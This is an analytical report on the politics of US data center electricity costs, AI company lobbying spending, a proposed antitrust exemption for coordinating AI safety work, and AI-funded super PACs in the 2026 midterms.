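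In January the administration had also announced a bipartisan agreement directing PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for a region from New Jersey to Illinois, to make data centers pay for their own energy. The agreement put political pressure on PJM, but PJM still needed FERC's approval to change its tariff, the document that sets its rates and terms of service.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

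The bill that came closest to passing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), would have written a weak version of parts of the pledge into law. Castor and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, wrote it as an amendment to a 1978 law that gives state utility regulators a list of standards to consider. According to the bill's official title, the new standard would cover recovery of the "full, incremental costs" of upgrades for large customers. States would have to begin considering the standard within a year of enactment and finish within two, but they could reject it.

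Some supporters described the bill as stronger than it was. The Office of Rep. Julie Fedorchak (2026), a North Dakota Republican, said it would require data centers to cover the full cost of their service and to give financial assurances up front, in case demand changes after a utility has built for it. Such assurances would address the cancelled projects in the table, but they were part of the standard that states would only have to consider.

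The first version of the bill, which a House subcommittee approved in June, covered any project that needed 100 megawatts or more, according to Argus Media's *House committee advances data center power bill* (2026). Microsoft and Google endorsed that version. Before the full committee voted on July 21, its leaders narrowed the bill to data centers. According to btw.media, the amended text applied to sites with a combined peak demand of at least 100 megawatts that use electricity mainly for computing and data storage. The committee approved the amended bill 52 to 0.

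The Data Center Coalition had supported the first version but opposed the second. Its president, Josh Levi, argued that the change singled out one industry and left the public exposed to costs from other growing industries (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). The American Iron and Steel Institute and the Industrial Energy Consumers of America, which represent industrial users, endorsed the change. The institute said it would let steelmakers keep investing and creating jobs.

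The coalition's argument is sound on engineering grounds. A steel mill that draws 100 megawatts can need the same new line as a data center that draws as much. Under the narrowed standard, the data center would pay for its own line, while the utility could spread the cost of the mill's line over all its customers, including the data center. Levi spoke of everyday Americans, but the coalition's members would also pay part of that cost.

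The case for the narrower bill is that data centers caused the problem. US electricity demand had been roughly flat for years before the building boom began, about two years before FERC's June orders. But a 100-megawatt threshold would already have excluded most factories, and factories above it can raise bills in the same way. This bill forced no state to do anything. The coalition may have worried more about a federal standard that named its industry, which a later Congress could make mandatory, than about the bill itself.

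Meta, Google and the Edison Electric Institute were among those that reported lobbying on the bill, but their filings don't state their positions. Google and Microsoft had not publicly withdrawn their support by July 22, although both belong to the coalition.

The House passed the bill on September 16 by 417 votes to 3, despite the coalition's opposition. Both lead sponsors and many of the Republican co-sponsors were in competitive races for reelection, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican also in a close race, then sought quick approval in the Senate, but an objection blocked it, as Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reported the next day.

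On September 30 a Senate motion to take up the bill failed 57 to 43, short of the 60 votes it needed. Four Democrats voted in favor, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted the law to require data centers to cover their costs. John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of denying Republicans a win before an election.

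Schumer and Husted each had a point. Schumer was right about what the bill required, but nearly every House Democrat had voted for the same text two weeks earlier. Husted's claim that the bill was the only available way to lower electricity prices is harder to defend, because the bill could at best stop some future costs from reaching households, and only in states that chose to adopt the standard.

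Many states were already adopting special rates for large users, a shift the bill would "largely reinforce," according to analysts at ClearView Energy Partners cited in Howland (2026), *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*. The bill expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless the Senate passes it first.

### The GRID Act

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) proposed a stricter bill, the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act (S. 3852), which would require new data centers to build their own generating capacity. More than a dozen second-quarter filings mentioned the bill, but it had made little progress by late July, and it also expires in January. Representative Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, introduced a bill in July that would require data centers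 to get their energy and water from independent sources.

A data center with its own power plant does not compete with households for electricity, which removes the most direct cause of higher bills. But if it leaves the shared grid altogether, it stops helping to pay the grid's fixed costs, and households lose the saving that PG&E forecast. People who live near the data center may also have a gas plant built near them.

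Some companies were already planning to supply part of their own power. Nvidia said it was working with a partner, Emerald AI, to design data centers that would bring new generation to the grid and reduce their demand when the grid is under strain. Nvidia had an interest in presenting data centers as good for the grid. It pointed out that North Dakota added 23 data centers and saw the largest fall in electricity prices of any state. That is a counterexample to the claim that data centers always raise prices, but it does not prove that data centers lowered prices in North Dakota, because fuel costs and spare capacity also affect prices.

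### FERC's rules for connecting large users

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could act without waiting for Congress. Energy Secretary Chris Wright's October 2025 directive to FERC drew more than 3,500 pages of public comments. The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts written comments filed in a public proceeding, so much of the industry's effort to influence FERC does not count as lobbying contacts.

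On June 18, 2026, FERC sent orders to all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction. Each had 60 days to show that its existing rules for large users were fair, or to propose new ones. They had to address:

- how to study requests for connection quickly, and whether newer transmission technology could replace some upgrades;
- how to stop costs from shifting to other customers, and how to publish what upgrades cost;
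- how to treat data centers located next to their own power plants;
- what service to offer customers willing to limit their use at busy times;
- how to study new power plants meant to serve large users nearby.

The orders did not change any tariff or prescribe rules for the operators to adopt, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's analysis, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators' answers were inadequate.

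FERC wanted grid operators to sign agreements with large users requiring them to pay their share of the costs. It also proposed requirements that get stricter at each stage of a study, so that developers of speculative projects would have to put up money or drop out. Construction Dive's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026) quoted Commissioner David Rosner saying that these rules would deter duplicate requests.

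Flexible service is probably the most valuable item to data center developers. Utilities build lines and plants for the few hours when demand is highest. A data center that can cut its power use in those hours may need fewer upgrades and can connect sooner. Wright had suggested that the studies for such customers take as little as 60 days. Commissioner Judy Chang supported flexible service but pointed out that it means running the grid with less slack than in the past.

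FERC left states to set the terms of retail sales and decide where developers may build. Gretchen Kershaw of Grid Strategies, a consulting firm, thought FERC had more authority than it used, but said that fast and lasting action is easier when there is less risk of lawsuits. The orders did not cover areas without a regional grid operator, including much of the West and Southeast. About a third of Americans live in those areas, and former FERC commissioner Allison Clements said they would not get the same protections on cost and transparency.

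Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also criticized that omission, although he preferred regional solutions over a single national rule. He doubted that 60 days was enough for problems that often take years to solve. The operators could ask for more time, and the main proposals arrived in November.

Before then, FERC rejected most of a separate plan from PJM, which wanted to be able to cut power to large users that did not bring matching new generation to the grid. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The decision shows why it is hard to make data centers pay for power plants through federal rules. FERC regulates the wholesale market, but data centers are usually retail customers, and states regulate retail service.

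The Energy Department pressed PJM on ratepayer protections in a rare filing at FERC. It argued that tracking whether projects open on time, shrink or disappear would help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

On November 16 the grid operators filed their proposals. PJM offered to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own generating capacity, or clearer information on costs. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reports filings from five of the six operators. The proposals were pending at FERC at the start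 of December.

### Federal permits

Data center developers would also benefit from faster federal permits for interstate gas pipelines and power lines that cross federal land. Amazon's late-2025 filing listed "grid modernization" and "energy production", and Anthropic lobbied on energy infrastructure in early 2026. These descriptions are too broad to show which changes to permitting law either company wanted.

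The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee was the Senate committee most likely to handle data center energy bills, but its chairman, Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, said in June that it had not identified them as a priority. By July he said concerns about data center energy were coming up in conversations about permitting reform. At the end of September, according to Roll Call, Congress had yet to substantially address the effects of data centers.

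Faster federal permits could help a utility finish a transmission line sooner, but they would not override a county that refuses to allow a data center. Local opposition blocked tens of billions of dollars of investment in 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures that Larreal and colleagues cite.

### The moratorium bills and public opinion

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a nationwide moratorium on data center construction. Their bills, S. 4214 and H.R. 9442, appeared often in the second-quarter lobbying filings. Food & Water Watch supports a moratorium. The Sierra Club had not endorsed a national one, and focused on making companies disclose how much electricity and water their data centers use.

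By late July, congressional leaders of both parties had declined to back a national halt. Cama credited the lobbying with at least holding off demands for one. The leaders' own views may explain their refusal just as well, since many Democrats disliked the idea and Trump was praising the industry as "real doers".

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, surprised colleagues in June by calling for a national moratorium on data centers. His call overshadowed the subcommittee's vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to PYMNTS, citing POLITICO. Pallone supported the bill but said it did not go far enough. A Democratic House would probably make him the committee's chairman, with significant control over its agenda, according to *House Committee Advances Data Center Energy Bill*, a summary by CREFC, a real estate finance association. The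 Democrats' victory in November therefore improved the prospects of a binding cost rule, and perhaps of a moratorium.

New York had already become the first state to enact a moratorium on large data centers. This gives companies that plan to build across the country a reason to want a federal rule limiting what states can do, similar to their argument for overriding state AI laws. But the federal proposals of 2026 offered them little help. FERC left siting to the states, the Ratepayer Protection Act concerned only costs, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bills would have extended New York's policy nationwide.

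The industry's public case is mainly about jobs and investment. Trump said in July that communities that want data centers are "the smart communities" because they get many jobs with little disruption. Technology companies may spend $7 trillion on new data centers by 2030, according to a projection that Larreal and colleagues cite, and the building boom has already been a large part of recent US economic growth. The construction unions' lobbying is good evidence that the work matters to their members. But much of the construction work ends when a data center opens, and the neighbors live with the building for decades.

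Residents complain most often about electricity bills, but also about water use and noise. Castor's 18 percent figure is the rise from all causes, and data centers account for only part of it. There is little public evidence on water and noise. Patrick Drupp of the Sierra Club told Cama that not much is known about how data centers use electricity, water and backup power, or about how much noise they make. The federal Energy Information Administration has begun to collect some energy statistics, and a bill from Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, would require companies to disclose more.

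In a Pew Research Center survey in March, about a third of Americans said data centers were harmful on balance to the environment, energy costs and life in nearby communities, according to Fortune. The rest did not necessarily approve of them. A national survey may also not show how strongly people feel in the places where companies want to build. Opponents held protests across the country on July 18, and the issue was on some local ballots in November.

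Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had protests in his own district. He told Cama that the builders had not been good at explaining the value of data centers to the communities around them. He said he wanted the companies to build but did not see a scenario "where they just do whatever they want."

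## July to September 2026: higher spending and the request for an antitrust exemption

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold 2026). That was almost the same as in the previous quarter and a year earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The $7.5 million is probably too high because it seems to count some payments twice, but the three companies' spending almost certainly rose.

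In the same months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing how to work together on AI safety. AI companies also asked the government for an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors coordinate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid.

### Seven quarters of company filings

The table shows each company's own lobbying total in millions of dollars. These totals should include payments to outside firms. A dash marks a missing figure.

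| Quarter | Meta | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | about 8.0 | – | – | 0.36 | 0.56 | about 0.95 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 5.8 | – | – | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 6.5 | – | – | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.44 or 1.46 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 1.29 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 5.99 | 3.57 | 2.69 | 1.97 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
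| Jul–Sep 2026 | 5.9 | – | – | – | – | – |

Issue One's figures would fill some of the gaps for Google and Microsoft, but they are based on a wider count. For the first quarter of 2026, Issue One reports $4.13 million for Alphabet, while Axios reports $2.9 million for Google alone.

The figures in the Nvidia column may not be fully comparable with each other or with Anthropic's. Nvidia did not register its own lobbyists until March 31, 2025, so the first figure probably consists mostly of outside firms' fees. For the last quarter of 2025, the investor news service Quiver Quantitative lists two reports, for $1.46 million and $1.44 million, one of which is presumably an amendment. Nvidia also used Method C for its report on early 2026, so its total, unlike Anthropic's, may include state and grassroots lobbying.

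The clearest trend in the table is the growth in Anthropic's lobbying spending. The company reported $100,000 for the first quarter of 2024, according to Legilist, and almost $2 million for the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia's spending peaked in the summer of 2025, when it was trying to regain permission to sell its H20 chip to China. Its rival AMD spent $1.5 million that quarter, up from $1.1 million in the previous one, Axios reported.

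Meta spent the most in the first quarter of both 2025 and 2026, then cut back. The drop in 2025 (Axios, 2025) was larger than the one in 2026. Because of this pattern, Meta's $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 is better compared with the $5.8 million it spent in the same quarter of 2025 than with the $7.1 million it spent in early 2026.

### Why POGO's total is higher

If spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose 23 percent to $7.5 million, the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their own filings for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. POGO's other comparisons also imply totals well above the companies' own. POGO counts about $37 million from the beginning of 2024 through September 2026, which leaves $29.5 million for the period before the third quarter.

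| Period | POGO's total, as implied | The three companies' own totals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2025 | $4.66 million | $3.83 million | $0.83 million |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $6.10 million | $4.42 million | $1.68 million |
| Jan 2024–Jun 2026 | $29.5 million | about $22.5 million | about $7 million |

The most likely explanation is that POGO added outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own, which counts the firms' fees twice. According to Oprysko's figures, Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and OpenAI paid them $330,000 for AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia also hires outside firms. It paid BGR $120,000 in the last quarter of 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2026), and an earlier filing shows $40,000 for the Vogel Group (U.S. Senate, 2025).

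Those four payments total almost $1 million, enough to explain the difference for the summer of 2025 but not the $1.68 million for the spring of 2026. Fees had probably risen by then. Anthropic hired Ballard Partners in March, so the second quarter was the first in which it would have paid the firm for all three months. POGO may also have mistakenly counted both an amended report and the original, which could add more than $1 million if the report was Nvidia's.

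Without the double-counting, the three companies spent roughly $5.4 million in the third quarter if the double-counted share was the same as in the second quarter, or about $5.8 million if the dollar amount was the same. Their spending would then have grown between 42 and 52 percent over the year, not 61 percent.

Even the lower estimate, a combined $5.4 million, would mean that at least one of the three companies spent more than in any earlier quarter. Their previous highs were $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.2 million for OpenAI and $1.9 million for Nvidia, a total of $5.07 million.

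The increase was not just part of a general boom in lobbying. Some Washington law and lobbying firms had record revenue in the third quarter, but others earned less from federal lobbying, according to Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms*.

Members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to a count that POGO cites from the American Action Forum, a policy group. The group classed about half of them as attempts to reduce harm from the technology. Some AI companies favor more oversight, as POGO notes, and Anthropic lobbies for binding rules for frontier labs. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore too sweeping when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

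### The essay and the talks

Around September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he wrote that government mediation would help companies coordinate the pace of AI development, and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

Sam Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so the talks began before the essay appeared. Lehane thought the three companies did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Antitrust regulators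 were already signaling that they were skeptical of granting one.

AI companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This request was much larger than the narrow waiver Amodei had described, and it fits poorly with Lehane's claim that OpenAI needed no waiver. The companies may have disagreed about what to ask for, or Lehane may have meant only the exchange of safety information, not an agreed slowdown.

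The request can account for only a little of the third quarter's lobbying, because less than three weeks of the quarter remained when Amodei published the essay. Time that lobbyists spent preparing the request in August would count toward the totals, but engineers' discussions with their counterparts at other labs would not, because those are not contacts with the government.

### Sharing warnings and agreeing to slow down

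Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically, and judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that also works on OpenAI's and Google's models. If it tells them how the jailbreak works, all three companies can fix their safeguards. An agreement to share this information wouldn't restrict what each company releases or when, so a court would probably consider its benefits. Congress exempted similar exchanges in a 2015 cybersecurity law, which allowed companies to share information about hacking threats without violating antitrust law.

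If the three agreed not to release more capable models for six months, customers would lose the improvements that competition would otherwise have brought, much as they would if three carmakers agreed to delay better engines. This kind of agreement would most need an exemption.

Good intentions would probably not protect AI companies in court if they agreed to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. If AI companies argued that competition makes their products dangerous, they would face the same problem, so they have a good reason to ask Congress for an exemption.

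Safety discussions can also reveal launch schedules. If one lab tells another that its next model failed a safety test because it helped with cyberattacks, the second lab learns that its rival's launch will probably be late. It can then slow its own launch without either company having agreed to anything. A narrow exemption would need rules about what the companies may tell each other and who else must be present. The government mediation Amodei suggested could help, since an official could collect test results from each company separately and pass on only the warnings.

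The companies were free to ask for an exemption together. Antitrust law generally does not punish competitors for jointly petitioning the government, under a doctrine that dates to a 1961 Supreme Court case about railroads lobbying against truckers. But the doctrine does not protect a private agreement that competitors carry out while waiting for an answer.

### The case for coordination

The argument for an exemption is that no company can slow down alone. Two labs might have equally good new models that each need three more months of safety testing. If only one lab waits, the other takes its customers, and the public still gets an undertested model. Neither would fall behind if both waited, and the testing would get done. But each lab does better commercially by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both are likely to release early without an agreement. A public promise to wait does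 not solve this, because either lab can break it.

This argument depends on who is outside the agreement. A pause by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not bind Meta or xAI, and no American exemption could bind a Chinese developer. Chinese open-weight models already rivaled Claude Opus 4.8 in June. If the best Chinese models are six months behind, a six-month pause could erase the American lead, and the labs would then feel the same pressure as before. They would still have gained six months for testing. How much that helps depends on whether the labs know which problems to fix and can fix them in that time.

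Congress could also slow everyone down by requiring a test before any company releases a very capable model. Companies would not need an antitrust exemption to follow such a law, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy among them. The law would cover American companies that refused to join a voluntary pact, and officials rather than the leading labs would decide how long the testing took. Congress had not passed such a law, though, and the administration's own testing framework was voluntary.

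### "Moat-digging"

The administration's reply refers to a moat, a business term for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, made a similar point about safety rules in general. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," he said, as quoted in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Earle reports that some members of Congress also suspect the companies of wanting to control the market they dominate. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) goes further and calls big business the "father of the regulations", which would mean that big business doesn't need to capture them.

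The strength of the objection depends on what the exemption allows. A purely voluntary pause would be an odd way for the leading labs to protect their position, because everyone else could catch up while they paused. The objection is much stronger if the leading labs also get to set the safety standard that every newcomer must meet. They could choose tests that they already pass and that cost millions of dollars to run, and start-ups would have to pay for those tests without having had any say in the standard.

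A slowdown could leave customers worse off even if it shut out no rivals. With less pressure to improve, the labs could keep charging the same price for older models and spend less on training new ones. Those savings give them a financial reason to want a slowdown, even if they also sincerely believe it is needed for safety. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two motives apart, so the details of an exemption matter more than the companies' sincerity. An exemption limited to exchanging warnings would give them little chance to raise prices or exclude anyone, but one that covers the pace of development would give them a chance to do both, and would need an end date, government supervision and a way for smaller companies to object.

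### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, about six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action in federal court in Northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company). They allege that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs claim this harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want a jury trial, an order to stop the alleged coordination, and treble damages, which are three times their proven losses.

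Unlike most antitrust plaintiffs, who have to look for evidence of a secret deal, these plaintiffs argue that the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan reports that they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and rely entirely on press reports and executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and OpenAI's response as the acceptance. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

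The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's statement that some conversations would need a waiver shows that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows that they went ahead anyway. They add that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to coordinate.

The public evidence of an agreement is weaker than this account implies. Amodei called for coordination on pace, but Lehane confirmed only that the companies were working together on safety, which could mean no more than exchanging test results. He named Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners but did not mention SpaceXAI. Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption is also ambiguous. He may have meant that OpenAI would join a slowdown without one, or that the work it had in mind was already legal.

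The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed them. Because subscribers pay for a product that keeps changing, a court would need to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged slowdown and how much less the actual ones were worth. That is difficult because, by the plaintiffs' own account, the agreement was only days old when they sued. They may be more likely to win an order to stop the coordination than a large award.

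Even a weak case could discourage the labs from cooperating. A company's lawyers might advise against joint safety meetings, including harmless ones, if anything an executive says about them could become evidence. The best practical argument for a narrow exemption is probably that it would let companies warn each other about dangerous flaws without first having to win a lawsuit.

### The FTC's subpoenas

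The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, had also sent civil subpoenas by mid-October. POGO mentioned them as an example of how executive agencies can affect AI companies' fortunes. An agency can use a civil subpoena to demand documents or testimony long before it decides whether anyone broke the law. The FTC also enforces consumer protection law, so the subpoenas alone do not show that it was investigating the safety talks.

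The companies' responses to the FTC and the court will barely affect their lobbying totals, because neither counts as lobbying under the LDA. Asking Congress for an exemption does count, so any work on that request from October onward belongs in the fourth-quarter filings, due in January 2027.

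## Campaign spending, the November midterms and their aftermath

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That was about four times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported spending on federal lobbying between January 2025 and June 2026. Two rival networks spent most of the money. Leading the Future, whose largest donors are technology investors and OpenAI's president, wants light regulation. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

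### How election money differs from lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers paid contact with officeholders, while spending to influence federal elections falls under federal election law and is reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A super PAC may take unlimited sums from companies and individuals, but it may not give money to candidates or plan its advertising with them. Corporations and very rich donors have been a growing source of election money since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

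Unlike lobbying forms, election reports show a group's position. A super PAC must name the candidate each advertisement is about and tick "support" or "oppose". For example, the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, lists $220,616.55 for text messages and other media about Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma.

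Donors can still stay hidden by giving to a nonprofit that does not have to name them. The nonprofit can give money to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as the donor, or run "issue ads" that praise or criticize a candidate's record on AI. According to NOTUS, if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total. Both networks include such a nonprofit, Build American AI on Leading the Future's side and Public First Action on the other.

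The final recipients of the money can also be hard to identify. In May, the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, had each sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations registered on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

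### The donors and their lobbying budgets

Leading the Future's main committee raised $75.1 million, almost all of it from four people, according to the *Leading the Future* page of Citation Needed's election-money tracker, run by the writer Molly White. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

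Citation Needed puts the whole network's fundraising at $80.8 million, but that probably counts some money twice. It includes $5.5 million raised by Think Big, and Transformer's *Think Big* shows that nearly all of Think Big's money came from Leading the Future. About $76 million is a better estimate. In April the network announced a much higher figure, more than $140 million for itself and its affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money given to the nonprofit, whose donors are not public.

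Meta set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, Forge the Future PAC and Making Our Tomorrow PAC, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, counted $65 million from Meta in two committees that were dormant as of June, and found that Meta's groups had spent only $1.9 million on candidates. The count ended five months before the election, so the final spending may be higher.

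Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The group could spend it on other work, such as educating the public about AI policy, though news stories often treat the gift as campaign money. By the end of June the group said it had raised $80 million, and Anthropic had not given again, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

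Other donors must therefore have supplied the money that Public First Action passed to its super PACs. FEC records show about $24 million in such transfers, and the original donors are undisclosed. This money was most of the funding for the network, which campaigns for transparency from AI companies. Citation Needed's *Public First* also lists almost $3.2 million in disclosed donations from Anthropic employees to the network's main super PAC, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

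The table compares the largest known gifts with lobbying by the same donors or their companies.

| Donor | Political gifts for 2026 | Federal lobbying, January 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $50 million | their firm paid outside lobbyists $1 million for AI-related work in 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | OpenAI spent $5.2 million |
| Meta | $65 million, mostly unspent by June | $39.4 million |
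| Anthropic | $20 million, not for federal elections | $6.7 million |

The $25 million the Brockmans gave in September 2025 was their own money, not OpenAI's. By comparison, OpenAI spent $920,000 on lobbying that quarter, a company record at the time, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

Lobbying costs less than campaigning because it mainly involves paying for a few people's time. Congress has only 535 members, so a company can usefully hire only so many lobbyists, while a campaign has to reach hundreds of thousands of voters through paid advertising. Meta is the exception in the table. Its lobbying budget is of the same order as its political contributions because it already had a large Washington operation before it took up AI.

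### What the groups wanted and what they advertised

Leading the Future's main aim was preemption of state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, wrote that the group also aimed to punish lawmakers who push for state rules.

Public First wanted stronger oversight of AI developers and opposed blocking state laws unless Congress replaced them with adequate protections. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic said it gave because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" flowed to opponents of regulation. Critics suggest Anthropic simply wants rules that would help its own business, according to Citation Needed.

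Viewers could easily miss some ads' connection to AI. For the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another ad called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom American Mission supported, a "MAGA warrior".

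The contradiction makes sense if the network wanted allies in both parties. Voters in each primary saw a message that suited them, and the winner would know who had paid for it. But winning on such ads gives a candidate no mandate to weaken AI rules, because the ads were not about those rules.

### Races that drew money from both networks

Each network spent through one committee for Democrats and one for Republicans. The figures for Think Big, Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values are FEC data as of December 1. The other two figures are from November 22.

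| Committee | Network | Spent on federal candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Democratic) | Leading the Future | $18.8 million |
| American Mission (Republican) | Leading the Future | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future (pro-data center) | Leading the Future | $2.5 million |
| Jobs and Democracy (Democratic) | Public First | $18.5 million |
| Defending Our Values (Republican) | Public First | $7.9 million |

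The most expensive fight between them was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million for him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. By early June, two other groups had spent about $2.5 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

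Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner did not oppose regulation. Super PACs spent about twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, so the result can't be explained simply by which side spent more. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But legislators in other states could conclude that writing an AI law may bring $8 million in attack ads if they later run for Congress.

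Both networks backed Kevin Hern in Oklahoma's Senate race. Defending Our Values spent $808,341 to support him, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, in addition to American Mission's spending. The two groups disagree about AI regulation, so Hern cannot have shared both of their agendas in full. One may have misjudged him, or both may have wanted access to a likely senator. Either way, his result could not show which side's policy voters preferred.

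### The November results

Democrats won both houses on November 3. The law firm WilmerHale's mid-November client briefing, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), listed at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for Democrats and 169 and 44 for Republicans, with a few races still undecided.

In its biggest general election effort, Leading the Future spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that this was the only competitive race the network entered in the general election, and concluded that industry groups had done poorly while pro-safety groups "won big".

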